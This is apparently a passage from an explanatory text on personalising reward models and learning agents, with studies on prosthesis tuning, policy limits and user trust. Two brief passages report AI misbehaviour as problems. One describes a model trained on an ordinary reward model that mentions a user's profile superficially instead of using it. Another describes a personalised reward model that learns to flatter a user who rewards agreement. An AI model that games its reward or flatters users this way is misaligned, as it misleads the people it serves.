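A second choice of B raises this to 97%.

Suppose the user doesn't mind noise on most days, but had an important phone call that morning. Both answers were honest, and plan B was the better plan for that morning. The program still draws the wrong conclusion because, apart from a mistake by the user, it has only one explanation for a choice of B.

A better program would allow for the user having a temporary reason for a choice. Suppose it starts with a 40% chance that w is 0.5, a 40% chance that w is 0.1, and a 20% chance that w is 0.1 but something makes quiet unusually important that day. The table shows how the two programs respond if the user picks B twice that morning and A on another day.

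| Answers so far | P(w = 0.5), noise weight only | P(w = 0.5), allowing for a temporary reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| B | 84% | 59% |
| B, B | 97% | 65% |
| B, B, then A on another day | 28% | 2% |

Cleaning quietly is the robot's best choice whenever the probability that w is 0.5 is above 25%. So at the end the first program still picks the slow, quiet plan, while the second has switched to the quick one. Asking a third time on the morning of the call would have raised the first program's probability that w is 0.5 to 99%. The second program's probability could not have risen above two-thirds that morning, because a phone call would explain further choices of B as well as a lasting dislike of noise would.

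A designer can't list every reason a person might have for an answer, but spreading the questions over several days and varying the trade-offs helps narrow down the reasons. For example, being on a phone call can explain why someone chose a quiet plan over a quick one, but not how they chose between a quick plan and a thorough one.

### Learning from other users first

A new user has to answer fewer questions if the program has already learned how people tend to differ. To learn this, it needs feedback linked to the people who gave it. PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, supplies such feedback for language models. The researchers asked 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers as they went.

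People's backgrounds affected what they talked about, with older participants more likely to discuss elections, for example. The ranking of the models also changed depending on whose scores the researchers counted, so companies that tested the same models on different groups could reach different conclusions about which was best. The participants came from an online research platform and mostly wrote in English, which limits how much of the world they represent. Each held only about five conversations, so even with this data a program has to learn a person's tastes from a small sample.

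Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone's preferences are mixtures of a few shared rewards. If x is the request and y the answer, the reward for one user is

w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + wₖRₖ(x, y)

All users share the rewards R₁ to Rₖ, but each user has their own weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The program learns the shared rewards and the weights together from many users' comparisons, giving each user equal influence however many comparisons they made. For a new user, it keeps the shared rewards fixed and looks for the weights that best explain that person's answers.

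The cleaning robot's reward function has this form, with one reward for speed and another for quiet. A user with w = 0.5 puts two-thirds of their weight on speed and a third on quiet. But the robot's designer chose those two terms, whereas LoRe learns unnamed rewards from data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from a similar formula and separates the preferences users share from those on which they differ, so that researchers can examine each part.

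Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted the preferences of new users better than earlier methods did. It can still fail for people whose tastes are unlike those of earlier users. The weights can't be negative, so when all the shared rewards rank one answer above another, every mixture of them does too. For example, if they all score a cheerful answer above a dry one, the program can't represent a user who prefers the dry one, no matter how much feedback that user gives.

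If answers are perfectly reliable, a method like this needs at least ten well-chosen comparisons to tell apart 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, kinds of user. If one answer in six is wrong, the rough estimate for InstructGPT's raters, each comparison provides only about a third as much information, and the same task takes nearly 30. Real questions are less well chosen, so the true number is higher. Methods that store only a few numbers per user are attractive for this reason. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each user a small matrix that adjusts the reward model, combined with a larger matrix that all users share. Each user's matrix can express more than a few weights can, but if it had 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the program would have to fit 32,768 numbers to each person.

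### Reading a description from the answers

*Variational preference learning*, which Poddar and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, uses two neural networks. An encoder reads a user's comparisons and turns them into a list of numbers, z, that describes the user. A reward model then scores each answer with z as an extra input:

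P(the user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

where σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's loss. The program trains both networks together on many users. For a new user it only has to run the encoder on their answers, without fitting any weights.

The encoder produces a range of possible values for z, which is wide when the user's answers leave much uncertain. The program can therefore choose the question that would narrow the range most. Poddar and colleagues tested the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks, and found that choosing questions this way significantly reduced the number needed. Bose and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, object that such methods need a lot of data from each user and work poorly for new users who have given little feedback. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human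 Feedback* (2026) tries to reduce the danger of a vague description by letting z affect the score strongly when a user's answers give a clear signal and only weakly when they don't.

Poddar and colleagues also point out a problem with the scale of the rewards. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and the model may learn differences of 2 points for one user and 200 for another. If the developer trains one policy to serve both, the second user's wishes can dominate the training, even though there is no evidence that this user cares more.

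A personalised reward is only useful if it changes what the agent does, but training a separate language model for every user would cost far too much. Bose and colleagues point to a cheaper method. The developer trains one model for each shared reward, then combines the models according to a user's weights when that user asks a question. Finding out whether people like the result is harder. A researcher can test a reward model by hiding some of a person's past choices and predicting them, but the people whose choices make up an old dataset aren't available to judge newly written answers. Researchers usually ask a language model to judge instead, and Bose and colleagues warn that such judges favour majority tastes, which is a serious fault in a test of personalisation.

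### Written profiles

Users can also describe themselves in words. A user who tells the cleaning robot "I take calls at home in the mornings" gives it an explanation that no number of comparisons between plans A and B would have supplied. The robot may still need to ask how many extra minutes of cleaning the user would accept for a quiet morning.

Language models can read such profiles directly, but training them to use profiles well is difficult. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained against an ordinary reward model learned to mention the profile instead of using it. In one of their examples, a user asks for hotel restaurants with healthy, light meals near a robotics exhibition. The answer addresses her by name, brings up her Tesla and compares the restaurant's atmosphere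 to the precision of the servo motors she works with. It ends with a note that it has taken her background into account.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the ordinary reward model with one that first writes a critique, then gives separate scores from −5 to 5:

score = 0.35 × helpfulness + 0.40 × personalisation + 0.25 × naturalness

Suppose the restaurant answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for personalisation and −3 for naturalness, for an overall score of 1.9. Following the critique, the model rewrites the answer to leave out the car and the motors. If the new version gets 3 on all three criteria, its overall score is 3.0. The model then trains on both the original and the edited answers.

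The researchers tested versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 questions with user profiles. A language model compared each answer with one from GPT-4o, and the win rates below are corrected for length.

| Training method | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8% | 995 |
| Reward model that writes critiques | 59.5% | 409 |
| The same, with edited answers added | 64.1% | 447 |

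The larger Qwen2.5-14B reached a win rate of 76.8% with the full method, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4.1. With 300 questions, each win rate is uncertain by roughly 5 or 6 percentage points. The gain from edited answers alone could therefore be partly luck, but the whole improvement over the ordinary reward model is too large to be explained that way. Surprisingly, training on a random half of the edited answers worked better than training on the best-scoring half (64.1% against 57.0%). Zhu and colleagues think the model needs to learn from poor answers as well as good ones.

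A model wrote the critiques, not users, and the study measured how well an answer suited a written description. The judge agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but the experts were also judging on behalf of someone else, and only the woman at the exhibition, for example, could say whether she minded hearing about her car.

### What patients and professionals choose

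A personalised agent follows the user's preferences, so it matters how those preferences compare with a professional's judgement. Some of the most direct evidence comes from studies of tuning artificial legs and other walking aids. The patient feels how the device behaves, while the prosthetist who fits it watches the patient walk. The studies that compared patients' preferences with professionals' judgements did not use reinforcement learning.

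In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, Shepherd and Rouse (2020) had seven patients walk on an artificial foot whose ankle stiffness a motor could change. Several of the study's seven prosthetists watched each patient. After every short walk, the patient and the prosthetists indicated whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer, without seeing one another's answers. Each patient did this 39 times, at 13 levels of stiffness, and later did extra trials close to their preferred level.

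On average, the prosthetists preferred an ankle 26% stiffer than the patients did. The gap was 40% to 50% for two patients and small for two others. Patients were also far more consistent. Shepherd and Rouse report a variation around each person's preferred stiffness of 5.6% for patients and 23% for prosthetists. In one common commercial foot, neighbouring stiffness grades differ by about 11%. Under the study's model of how people answer, if an ankle were 11% too stiff, a patient would ask for a softer one about 97% of the time and a prosthetist about 68% of the time.

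In the choice formula, patients had the higher β. Part of this advantage came from the experiment, because the patients had about half an hour of practice and the prosthetists had to judge by eye. Some patients also adjusted how they used their knees, which hid the changes from anyone watching. Greater consistency doesn't show whose preference was better, and Shepherd and Rouse say they can't tell because no correct stiffness is known.

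When patient and prosthetist then chose a stiffness together, neither side consistently prevailed. One patient, who had been very consistent when choosing alone, moved far towards the prosthetist's choice, explaining that the prosthetist might know what was best in the long run. In another pair, the prosthetist mostly deferred to the patient because the changes were too small to see.

Patients may be consistent and still choose settings that tire them. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) gave seven patients a dial to set the ankle's stiffness while they walked on a treadmill. The stiffness they chose made the movements of their two legs most alike, but it was not significantly correlated with how much energy they used. Six of the seven also wanted a softer ankle at their normal pace than at a faster or slower one, so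 a single setting would not have suited them at every speed. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, two patients told a researcher which settings they liked, and both used more energy with those settings than with any others tested. One found his settings comfortable at first but said they "didn't feel good later".

Professionals' choices have the same weakness. In *Choosing appropriate prosthetic ankle work to reduce the metabolic cost*, Ingraham, Choi and colleagues (2018) tested a powered ankle on ten patients and analysed the results for nine. The prosthetists, aiming to imitate a natural ankle, had set the power at an average of 41.6% of the maximum. The setting at which patients used least energy averaged 86.1% and reduced the energy cost of walking by about 9%. It was higher than the prosthetist's setting for all nine patients, though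 for some the saving was too small to distinguish from measurement error. The study did not measure the patients' preferences, but it shows that a professional standard can be consistently wrong for a particular purpose.

Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, measured patients' walking and the preferences of both patients and clinicians. Nine people who had had strokes tried 25 settings of a device that electrically stimulates the calf muscle, and compared them for safety, comfort and assistance. Thirty-six clinicians made the same comparisons from videos. The researchers fitted statistical models to the answers and to measurements of each patient's walk. According to these models, the best setting for pushing the body forward increased the push by 0.068 units. The patients' favourite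 settings typically reduced it by 0.030, and the clinicians' favourites left it unchanged. The settings that were best for the push tended to score below average with both groups.

### Letting preference decide within a safe range

Choe and colleagues then looked for settings that people would like and that would do no harm. They gave each setting a the score

P(a) + α × (g₁(a) + … + gₙ(a))

P(a) is how much the person likes the setting. Each g is negative when the setting makes one measure of walking worse than it is without stimulation, and 0 otherwise. The constant α determines how heavily these penalties count. The person's preference therefore decides among the settings that worsen none of these measures. On a scale where 0 is a person's average liking and 1 is their maximum, settings chosen to maximise one walking measure scored a median of −0.12, and settings that balanced preference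 with ten measures scored 0.55. These scores are predictions from the fitted models, and nobody has yet walked with the balanced settings.

Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, did use reinforcement learning. Their agent adjusts four settings of a powered knee, and its reward is

−(squared errors in the knee's angles + 0.3 × squared changes to the settings)

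so it earns most by reaching the target angles with small adjustments. Three people without amputations wore the knee on an adapter, and the agent reached the target for each of them in 8 to 18 adjustments, or at most 4.2 minutes of walking. Tuning a research prosthesis by hand can take up to five hours. The agent fitted the knee to each person's body, but the researchers chose the target, and they intend clinicians to choose it in practice. The wearer's preference had no place in the reward. Alili, Nalam and colleagues, in *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning*, propose making it the goal. In Liu and colleagues' formula, this would only require replacing the clinician's target with the patient's, and the target would still have to lie within the ranges that the researchers considered safe for walking.

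Choe and colleagues limit the user with a penalty, which a strong enough preference can outweigh. If a patient likes one setting 0.6 points more than another and the penalty for its harm to their walking is 0.5, the program still chooses that setting. Liu and colleagues instead use a fixed safe range that no preference can override. A cleaning robot could reasonably have both kinds of limit. A penalty for noise might let its owner accept a louder robot by giving speed a higher score, but the owner should have no way to turn off the sensor that stops it from running into a child.

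### Who sets the limits for language models

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue for letting users personalise a model within set limits. They expect personalised models to be more useful, give people more control, and work better for people poorly served by a model built for the average user. But a model that adapts to one person has to collect data about that person, and it can reinforce their prejudices, encourage dependence and leave people with less common ground. They therefore propose three tiers. Law would set restrictions that nobody can change, companies would add their own restrictions and requirements, and users would adapt the model within what remains. The paper is a policy proposal and doesn't test whether the tiers would work.

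OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution have a similar structure. The table is based on the Model Spec of December 2025 and the constitution of January 2026.

| Who decides | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The company that makes the model | "Root" rules that no instruction can override, such as refusing to help create weapons of mass destruction | "Hard constraints", such as giving no serious help with such weapons |
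| A business that builds a product on the model | Instructions within the company's rules | Instructions that can narrow or widen what users may change |
| The user | Requests within both sets of rules, including changes to style | Requests within both sets of rules, such as for crude language or harsh criticism |

Both documents also set defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. Under the Model Spec, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing. Under Anthropic's constitution, a user who wants to talk about personal troubles can ask the model to stop suggesting professional help, if nothing indicates a risk. The constitution relies more on the model's judgement, while the Model Spec assigns most of its rules an explicit level of authority.

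Some limits protect users from the business that deploys the assistant. Anthropic's constitution lets a business confine its assistant to questions about cooking. It doesn't let the business make the assistant deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Without such rules, a personalised assistant could use what it knows about a customer to sell them things they don't need.

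### Whose values the limits express

Designers' own values shape the limits they set. The staff of two American companies decide how explicit a love scene a model may write for a novelist in Lagos, or how frankly it may discuss drugs with a social worker in Lisbon. The example of the prosthetists shows how easily designers can mistake professional taste for a safety requirement. If Shepherd and Rouse's device had allowed only the stiffness that prosthetists preferred, it would have excluded settings that some patients reliably chose, even though nobody could have shown that those patients were wrong.

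Defenders of limits can reply that removing them would not remove the designers' values, because somebody still has to choose the features, the menu options and a new user's starting settings. They can add that a user's freedom can also harm other people, as when someone asks a model for help in harassing a former partner. The case for limits is convincing when others could be harmed, but weaker when only the user could be, because a default and a clear warning can often replace a ban. For example, the patient whose favourite settings stopped feeling good needed an easy way to change them later more than he needed a ban on them.

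Flattery is a harder case because a personalised reward model can learn that one user always rewards agreement, and lead the agent to agree without limit. A shared reward model would average that user's taste for agreement with everyone else's. OpenAI treated flattery as a fault in GPT-4o even though many users had liked it. A developer who does the same in a personalised model overrides a real preference for the user's own good, and should at least say so. The user could still ask for a gentler tone, but the model would keep pointing out flaws in, for example, a business plan.

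Companies can make their limits easier to accept by publishing them, giving a reason for each and asking the people affected, as in the public consultations on both companies' rules. But some people affected by a user's choices will never be asked. For example, an owner who sets the robot's weight on noise to zero and runs it at three in the morning has expressed a clear preference. The neighbours have no account with the manufacturer, so they have to rely on the local noise law.

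## How giving feedback changes a person's trust

An agent needs feedback from a person to adapt to them, and giving that feedback can change how much the person trusts the agent. For example, after a week of correcting a cleaning robot, its owner still has to decide whether to let it work unsupervised. An owner who trusts the robot too little will keep cleaning by hand, which wastes the training, while one who trusts it too much won't be watching when it picks the wrong cleaning fluid.

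### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

*Trust* is an attitude. Researchers often use Lee and See's (2004) definition, in which you trust an agent if you expect it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or letting the agent do a job. Someone short of time may rely on a system they distrust, and someone who trusts a system may still prefer to do the work themselves. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system only as much as its performance warrants.

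| Measure | What the researcher records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with statements such as "The system performs reliably" | What the person would do with something at stake |
| Repeated rating | A score or slider position every few tasks | How the person would have felt if nobody had kept asking |
| Estimated accuracy | The person's guess at how often the system is right | How much the errors matter to them |
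| Agreement | How often the person follows the system's advice | Whether they would have done the same anyway |
| Delegation | Whether the person lets the agent act for them | How close the decision was |

These measures show whether trust is calibrated only if the researcher also knows how well the system performs. Suppose a robot sorts 80% of the recycling correctly and its owner sorts 75%. An owner who believes the robot gets only 70% right will do the sorting and put five more items in every hundred in the wrong bin than the robot would. An owner who believes it gets 99% right is right to delegate, but may stop checking for batteries. A change that raises trust helps the owner who underestimates the robot and could harm the one who overestimates it.

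### Control makes people more willing to use an algorithm

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether some control over the results would make people more tolerant. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked in a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

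When people could not change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose to use the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts. People with some control also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed over the model's forecasts before they would choose to use it. Of those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust them by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% among those limited to 2. People in this last group moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. In a third experiment, people who had been able to modify the forecasts were more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose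 it again.

This is good evidence that a little control increases reliance, but adjusting a forecast differs from training an agent because it leaves the model itself unchanged. In the first two experiments, participants also chose before seeing any results. Someone might choose an adjustable model because they expect to correct its mistakes, even if their opinion of the model hasn't improved.

### Correcting mistakes may make them easier to remember

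Research on human teams suggests that people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input, and less when the leader ignores it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) similarly expected that people who gave feedback to a program would trust it more if it then improved, and less if it didn't.

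Their 153 participants, recruited online, looked at 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone said whether each result was right. One group also had to fix the mistakes, by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that the program would learn from this between rounds. The other group believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. The researchers had actually prepared all the boxes beforehand. Everyone saw 18 mistakes, but for some people the accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

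The people who fixed the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effect on trust was statistically significant but modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they had spent more time on them. They add that some participants may have found the corrections a nuisance.

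However, only the people who fixed boxes believed that the program was learning, so the two groups differed in both what they did and what they believed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two differences in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In the first of three new experiments, 107 people did the face task with the program's accuracy held at 80%. Some fixed boxes and others only marked results as right or wrong. Within each group, some believed the program was learning from them and others did not.

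Neither fixing boxes nor believing in the updates had a significant effect on trust. People who fixed boxes gave somewhat lower estimates of accuracy, but the result was borderline. Honeycutt and colleagues report p = 0.050, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.057. The only significant difference between the two kinds of feedback was that people who fixed boxes took a more negative view of how the program had changed.

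The researchers claim more than this in the abstract and introduction, where they write that correcting errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The evidence for lower trust comes from the 2020 experiment. The new result doesn't refute that finding, because a small effect is easy to miss with 107 people in four groups. It also isn't an independent test, because the researchers reused their 2020 data for two of those groups.

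### Corrections that are a matter of opinion

Many kinds of feedback depend on opinion, whereas a box around a face has one right place. Honeycutt and colleagues' other two experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had influenced it most. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. Some participants only reviewed the results, some also corrected the program's decisions, and some also edited the list of words.

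| Experiment | People | Most detailed feedback | Effect of feedback on trust | Perceived accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Fixing boxes | Lower | Depended on actual accuracy |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Fixing boxes | None detected | Fell |
| Textbooks, fixed order | 144 | Editing the word list | None detected | Rose |
| Textbooks, balanced order | 94 | Editing the word list | None detected | Rose |

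Honeycutt and colleagues think that people who correct a box feel they are repairing a faulty product, while people who choose words feel they are teaching the program to think as they do. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it, because none compared objective and subjective feedback directly and the textbook program also differed by explaining its decisions. Moreover, feedback had no detectable effect on trust in any of the three 2026 experiments.

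In all three experiments, the program was right 80% of the time in every round, but people thought the face program was getting worse and the textbook program was getting better. This happened whatever kind of feedback they gave, so the feedback can't explain it. Users' impressions can therefore mislead developers who ask them whether a product has improved.

None of these programs was a reinforcement learning agent, and none learned from the participants. Participants also had to judge every item, whereas most users of a product give feedback only when they choose to. Teaching an agent that visibly responds may affect trust differently. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, report that teaching a robot interactively can increase trust even when the robot learns imperfectly.

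The findings on control and correction can both be true. Dietvorst and colleagues let people change a forecast they were about to use, and paid them more if the forecast was good. The people who corrected boxes on photographs had no use for the corrected photographs, and they saw more mistakes in the next round. A product that asks its users for corrections should therefore let them benefit at once, for example by applying each correction to the task they are doing.

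### A robot that adopts a person's priorities

Personalisation gives people a more lasting benefit, because the agent starts to pursue what they want. Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether this raises trust. Fifty-four students played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town. At each site, a robotic adviser recommended either going straight in or first sending an armoured robot. Going in unprotected cost 5 points of health if a gunman was inside, while the armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy. The reward had the same form as the cleaning robot's:

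reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

Participants never told the adviser their w, so it could only estimate w from their choices, using Bayes' rule. Each person played three missions, and the adviser used a different strategy in each. In one, it kept its own weights and assumed that the person shared them. In another, it learned the person's weights and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. In the last, it learned the person's weights and adopted them.

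For the first 30 people, the adviser started with a good estimate of w, based on similar students in an earlier study. For the other 24, it started by treating every value of w as equally likely.

| Starting estimate and measure | Kept its own weights | Learned the person's weights but kept its own | Adopted the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
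| Good estimate: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| No estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No estimate: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

When the adviser started without a good estimate of the person's weights, adopting those weights raised trust considerably. Learning the weights without acting on them had almost no effect on trust, which makes sense because the person only sees the recommendations. When the adviser started with a good estimate, personalisation did not raise trust, and people said they would be less willing to rely on the adviser that adapted than on the one that never learned (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the small adjustments made the adviser harder to predict.

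A developer who already knows what most users want may therefore gain little trust by personalising further. The students in this study mostly put health before speed, so that conclusion could fail for a more varied group. The higher trust also came without a clear improvement in results. Bhat and colleagues scored each mission by the health and time remaining, weighted by the person's own stated priorities. In the group without a starting estimate, the adaptive adviser averaged 51.6 and the one that never learned averaged 45.9, but with 24 people that difference could easily be due to chance.

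### Trust also changes the feedback

The more people trust an agent, the less their agreement reveals about what they want. Bhat and colleagues assume that a person follows a recommendation with probability

P(follow) = t + (1 − t) × q

where t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that they would have chosen the same action on their own judgement. Suppose the adviser recommends the armoured robot. Someone who cares mainly about health would have chosen it 90% of the time, and someone who cares mainly about speed 20% of the time. The adviser starts with even odds on which kind of person it is dealing with.

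| Trust (t) | Health-minded person follows | Speed-minded person follows | P(health-minded) after the person follows | P(health-minded) after the person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 84% | 54% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | No refusals |

A refusal is equally informative at any level of trust below 1, but a highly trusting person seldom refuses. When such a person follows the advice, the adviser learns almost nothing about their wishes, because they would probably have followed it anyway. A program that ignored this would treat a trusting user's compliance as strong evidence that it had estimated their wishes correctly. Guo and colleagues' program kept a score of how far each human trainer could be trusted. An agent that learns from people's choices may need to estimate both how reliable a person is and how readily they defer to the agent.

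### Showing people what an update changed

Even sincere and careful feedback can make an agent worse. The owner of a cleaning robot might tell it to be quieter in the living room, then find that it also moves slowly and quietly in the empty garage. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell when an update has harmed an agent they are teaching.

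The agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and named a better action wherever they disagreed with its choice, which gives more information than only marking the action as bad. The program then searched a set of policies trained beforehand by reinforcement learning and proposed the one that agreed most with the person's corrections. This was quicker than retraining the agent, but feedback could only select among the existing policies.

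Solomon and colleagues divided 280 people into four groups:

| Group | What people saw after each update | Could they reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message that the agent had changed | No |
| Same board | The old and new policies side by side, on the board where the person had given feedback | Yes |
| Random board | Both policies on one of 18 boards, picked at random | Yes |
| Most revealing board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | Yes |

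In the group that saw only a notice and had to accept every update, 65% of the updates raised the agent's average score over the 18 boards, while 74% raised its score on the board where people had given their feedback. Some updates therefore fixed the problem a person had pointed out but caused worse ones elsewhere.

When an update had not improved the agent's average score, people who saw the same board made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the most revealing board were right 72.7% of the time. The researchers had told everyone with a choice that updates could make the agent worse, so a general warning was not enough to prevent these mistakes.

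As a rough illustration, suppose 35 of every 100 updates fail to help. Users who saw only the same board would miss about 20 of these failures, and users who saw the most revealing board would miss about 10. However, users who saw the same board were better at recognising when an update had helped on that board (89.8% against 77.7%).

Better choices led to better agents. The final agents scored 9.77 on average for people who had seen the most revealing boards, 9.02 for those who had seen random boards and 8.11 for those who had seen only a notice. The notice-only group could not reject updates, so the study can't show how much of its lower score came from lacking the comparison and how much from lacking that option.

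The participants then chose whether they or the agent should play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the most revealing boards delegated most often, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the random-board group. Their trust also seems to have been better calibrated, because those who delegated had better agents than those who didn't. There was no such difference in the other groups.

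Participants were about as satisfied with the same board as with the most revealing one, and they rated the same board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who chose a display by asking users which they liked would probably pick one that lets more harmful updates through.

The main lesson for designers is to keep the old policy, show people where the new one behaves differently, and let them reject it. Solomon and colleagues recommend a combination of this kind. The robot's owner, for example, should see that it now cleans the living room more quietly, to check that it learned what they wanted, and that it now cleans the garage more slowly for no benefit.

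Finding the most revealing example will be harder in a real product. Solomon and colleagues knew the correct reward function, so they could pick the board with the biggest difference in score. A household robot has to learn its owner's reward function from feedback, so it can't calculate that difference. It could instead look for situations in which the two policies behave most differently and let the owner judge which behaviour is better.

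One dramatic example can also mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on an 18th, the average rises by about 0.67 points, but a user shown only the most revealing board sees only the loss. Showing a few different cases, and how common each one is, would be fairer and would help users decide whether a rare failure matters, since a robot that is slow in the garage is more tolerable than one that knocks over a child's cot.

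People can also teach better when an agent shows what it has yet to learn. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) gives the example of a car that signals that its confidence is lowest when merging onto a motorway, so its teacher can demonstrate more merges. According to the review, such signals may raise trust because people can better predict where the robot will succeed or fail.

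The effect of feedback on trust depends on the task and how the feedback is presented. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested four kinds of feedback from a robot to the person sharing control of it. In a cluttered sorting task, a sparse visual display raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52, but a richer visual display and two kinds of audio did not raise it significantly. In a shelving task, none of the four raised trust significantly. The lack of an increase doesn't mean the feedback failed, because an accurate display of a robot's weaknesses should lower some people's trust.

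### Experts and novices lose trust differently

All these displays depend on people recognising mistakes. Anyone could learn the rules of the grid game, but many tasks take years of training. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people who had studied insects and related animals at university for at least a year with people who knew little or nothing about them.

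The 111 participants saw 40 photographs, each with a label that a program had supposedly chosen and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the choice. Only 19 of the labels were correct. Half of each group saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

Novices trusted the program more than it deserved, regardless of the order of the mistakes. They also overestimated its accuracy. Many could not tell when a label was wrong, and the sensible-looking highlights, which an expert had drawn by hand, may have reassured them.

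The experts' trust depended on the order in which they saw correct labels and mistakes. Those who saw correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change in their own words. Those who saw the mistakes first started with low trust and hardly raised it, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 experts said their trust had grown even slightly. One noticed that the program had become much more accurate, but said its earlier errors had been "too scandalous".

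Low trust in the program was reasonable over the whole session, because it was wrong more than half the time. But an expert who still distrusted it after a long run of correct labels was slow to use new evidence, so the experts were not simply better calibrated than the novices. Most of the novices were also studying computing, so the two groups may have differed in their attitudes to software as well as in their knowledge of insects.

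Nobody in this study was teaching the program, but the result matters for agents that learn from experts. A reinforcement learning agent usually makes its worst mistakes early in training. A physician who teaches one from the beginning sees those mistakes first, like the experts in the study who saw the errors first, and may still distrust the agent after it has become good. Training the agent to a reasonable standard before experts meet it would help. Showing them a representative mixture of successes and failures at the start, as Nourani and colleagues suggest, should also make their first impression more accurate.

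Novices need a different kind of help, because more practice with a system won't reveal errors they can't recognise. Nourani and colleagues recommend showing them examples of mistakes and explaining what is wrong. Novices who have the right to reject an update also need this help. A patient who compares two versions of a medical chatbot may well choose the friendlier one, unless someone points out that it has started recommending the wrong dose.

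### Trust in an agent that somebody else trained

Most people will use agents that other people have trained. A patient might put more trust in a powered knee trained by physiotherapists, or in one trained by other patients. None of these experiments varied who had trained an agent and then measured how much other people trusted it. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that thoughtful analysts had built the forecasting model, but they told everyone the same thing.

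A researcher could test this by giving two groups of patients identical prosthetic knees, and telling one group that physiotherapists had trained theirs and the other that patients had. If one group trusted its knees more, the difference would come from the description alone. A second comparison could use knees that physiotherapists or patients had actually trained, without telling the wearers which. It would show whether people can feel a difference in the training, and whether the knee they trust more also makes them less likely to fall.
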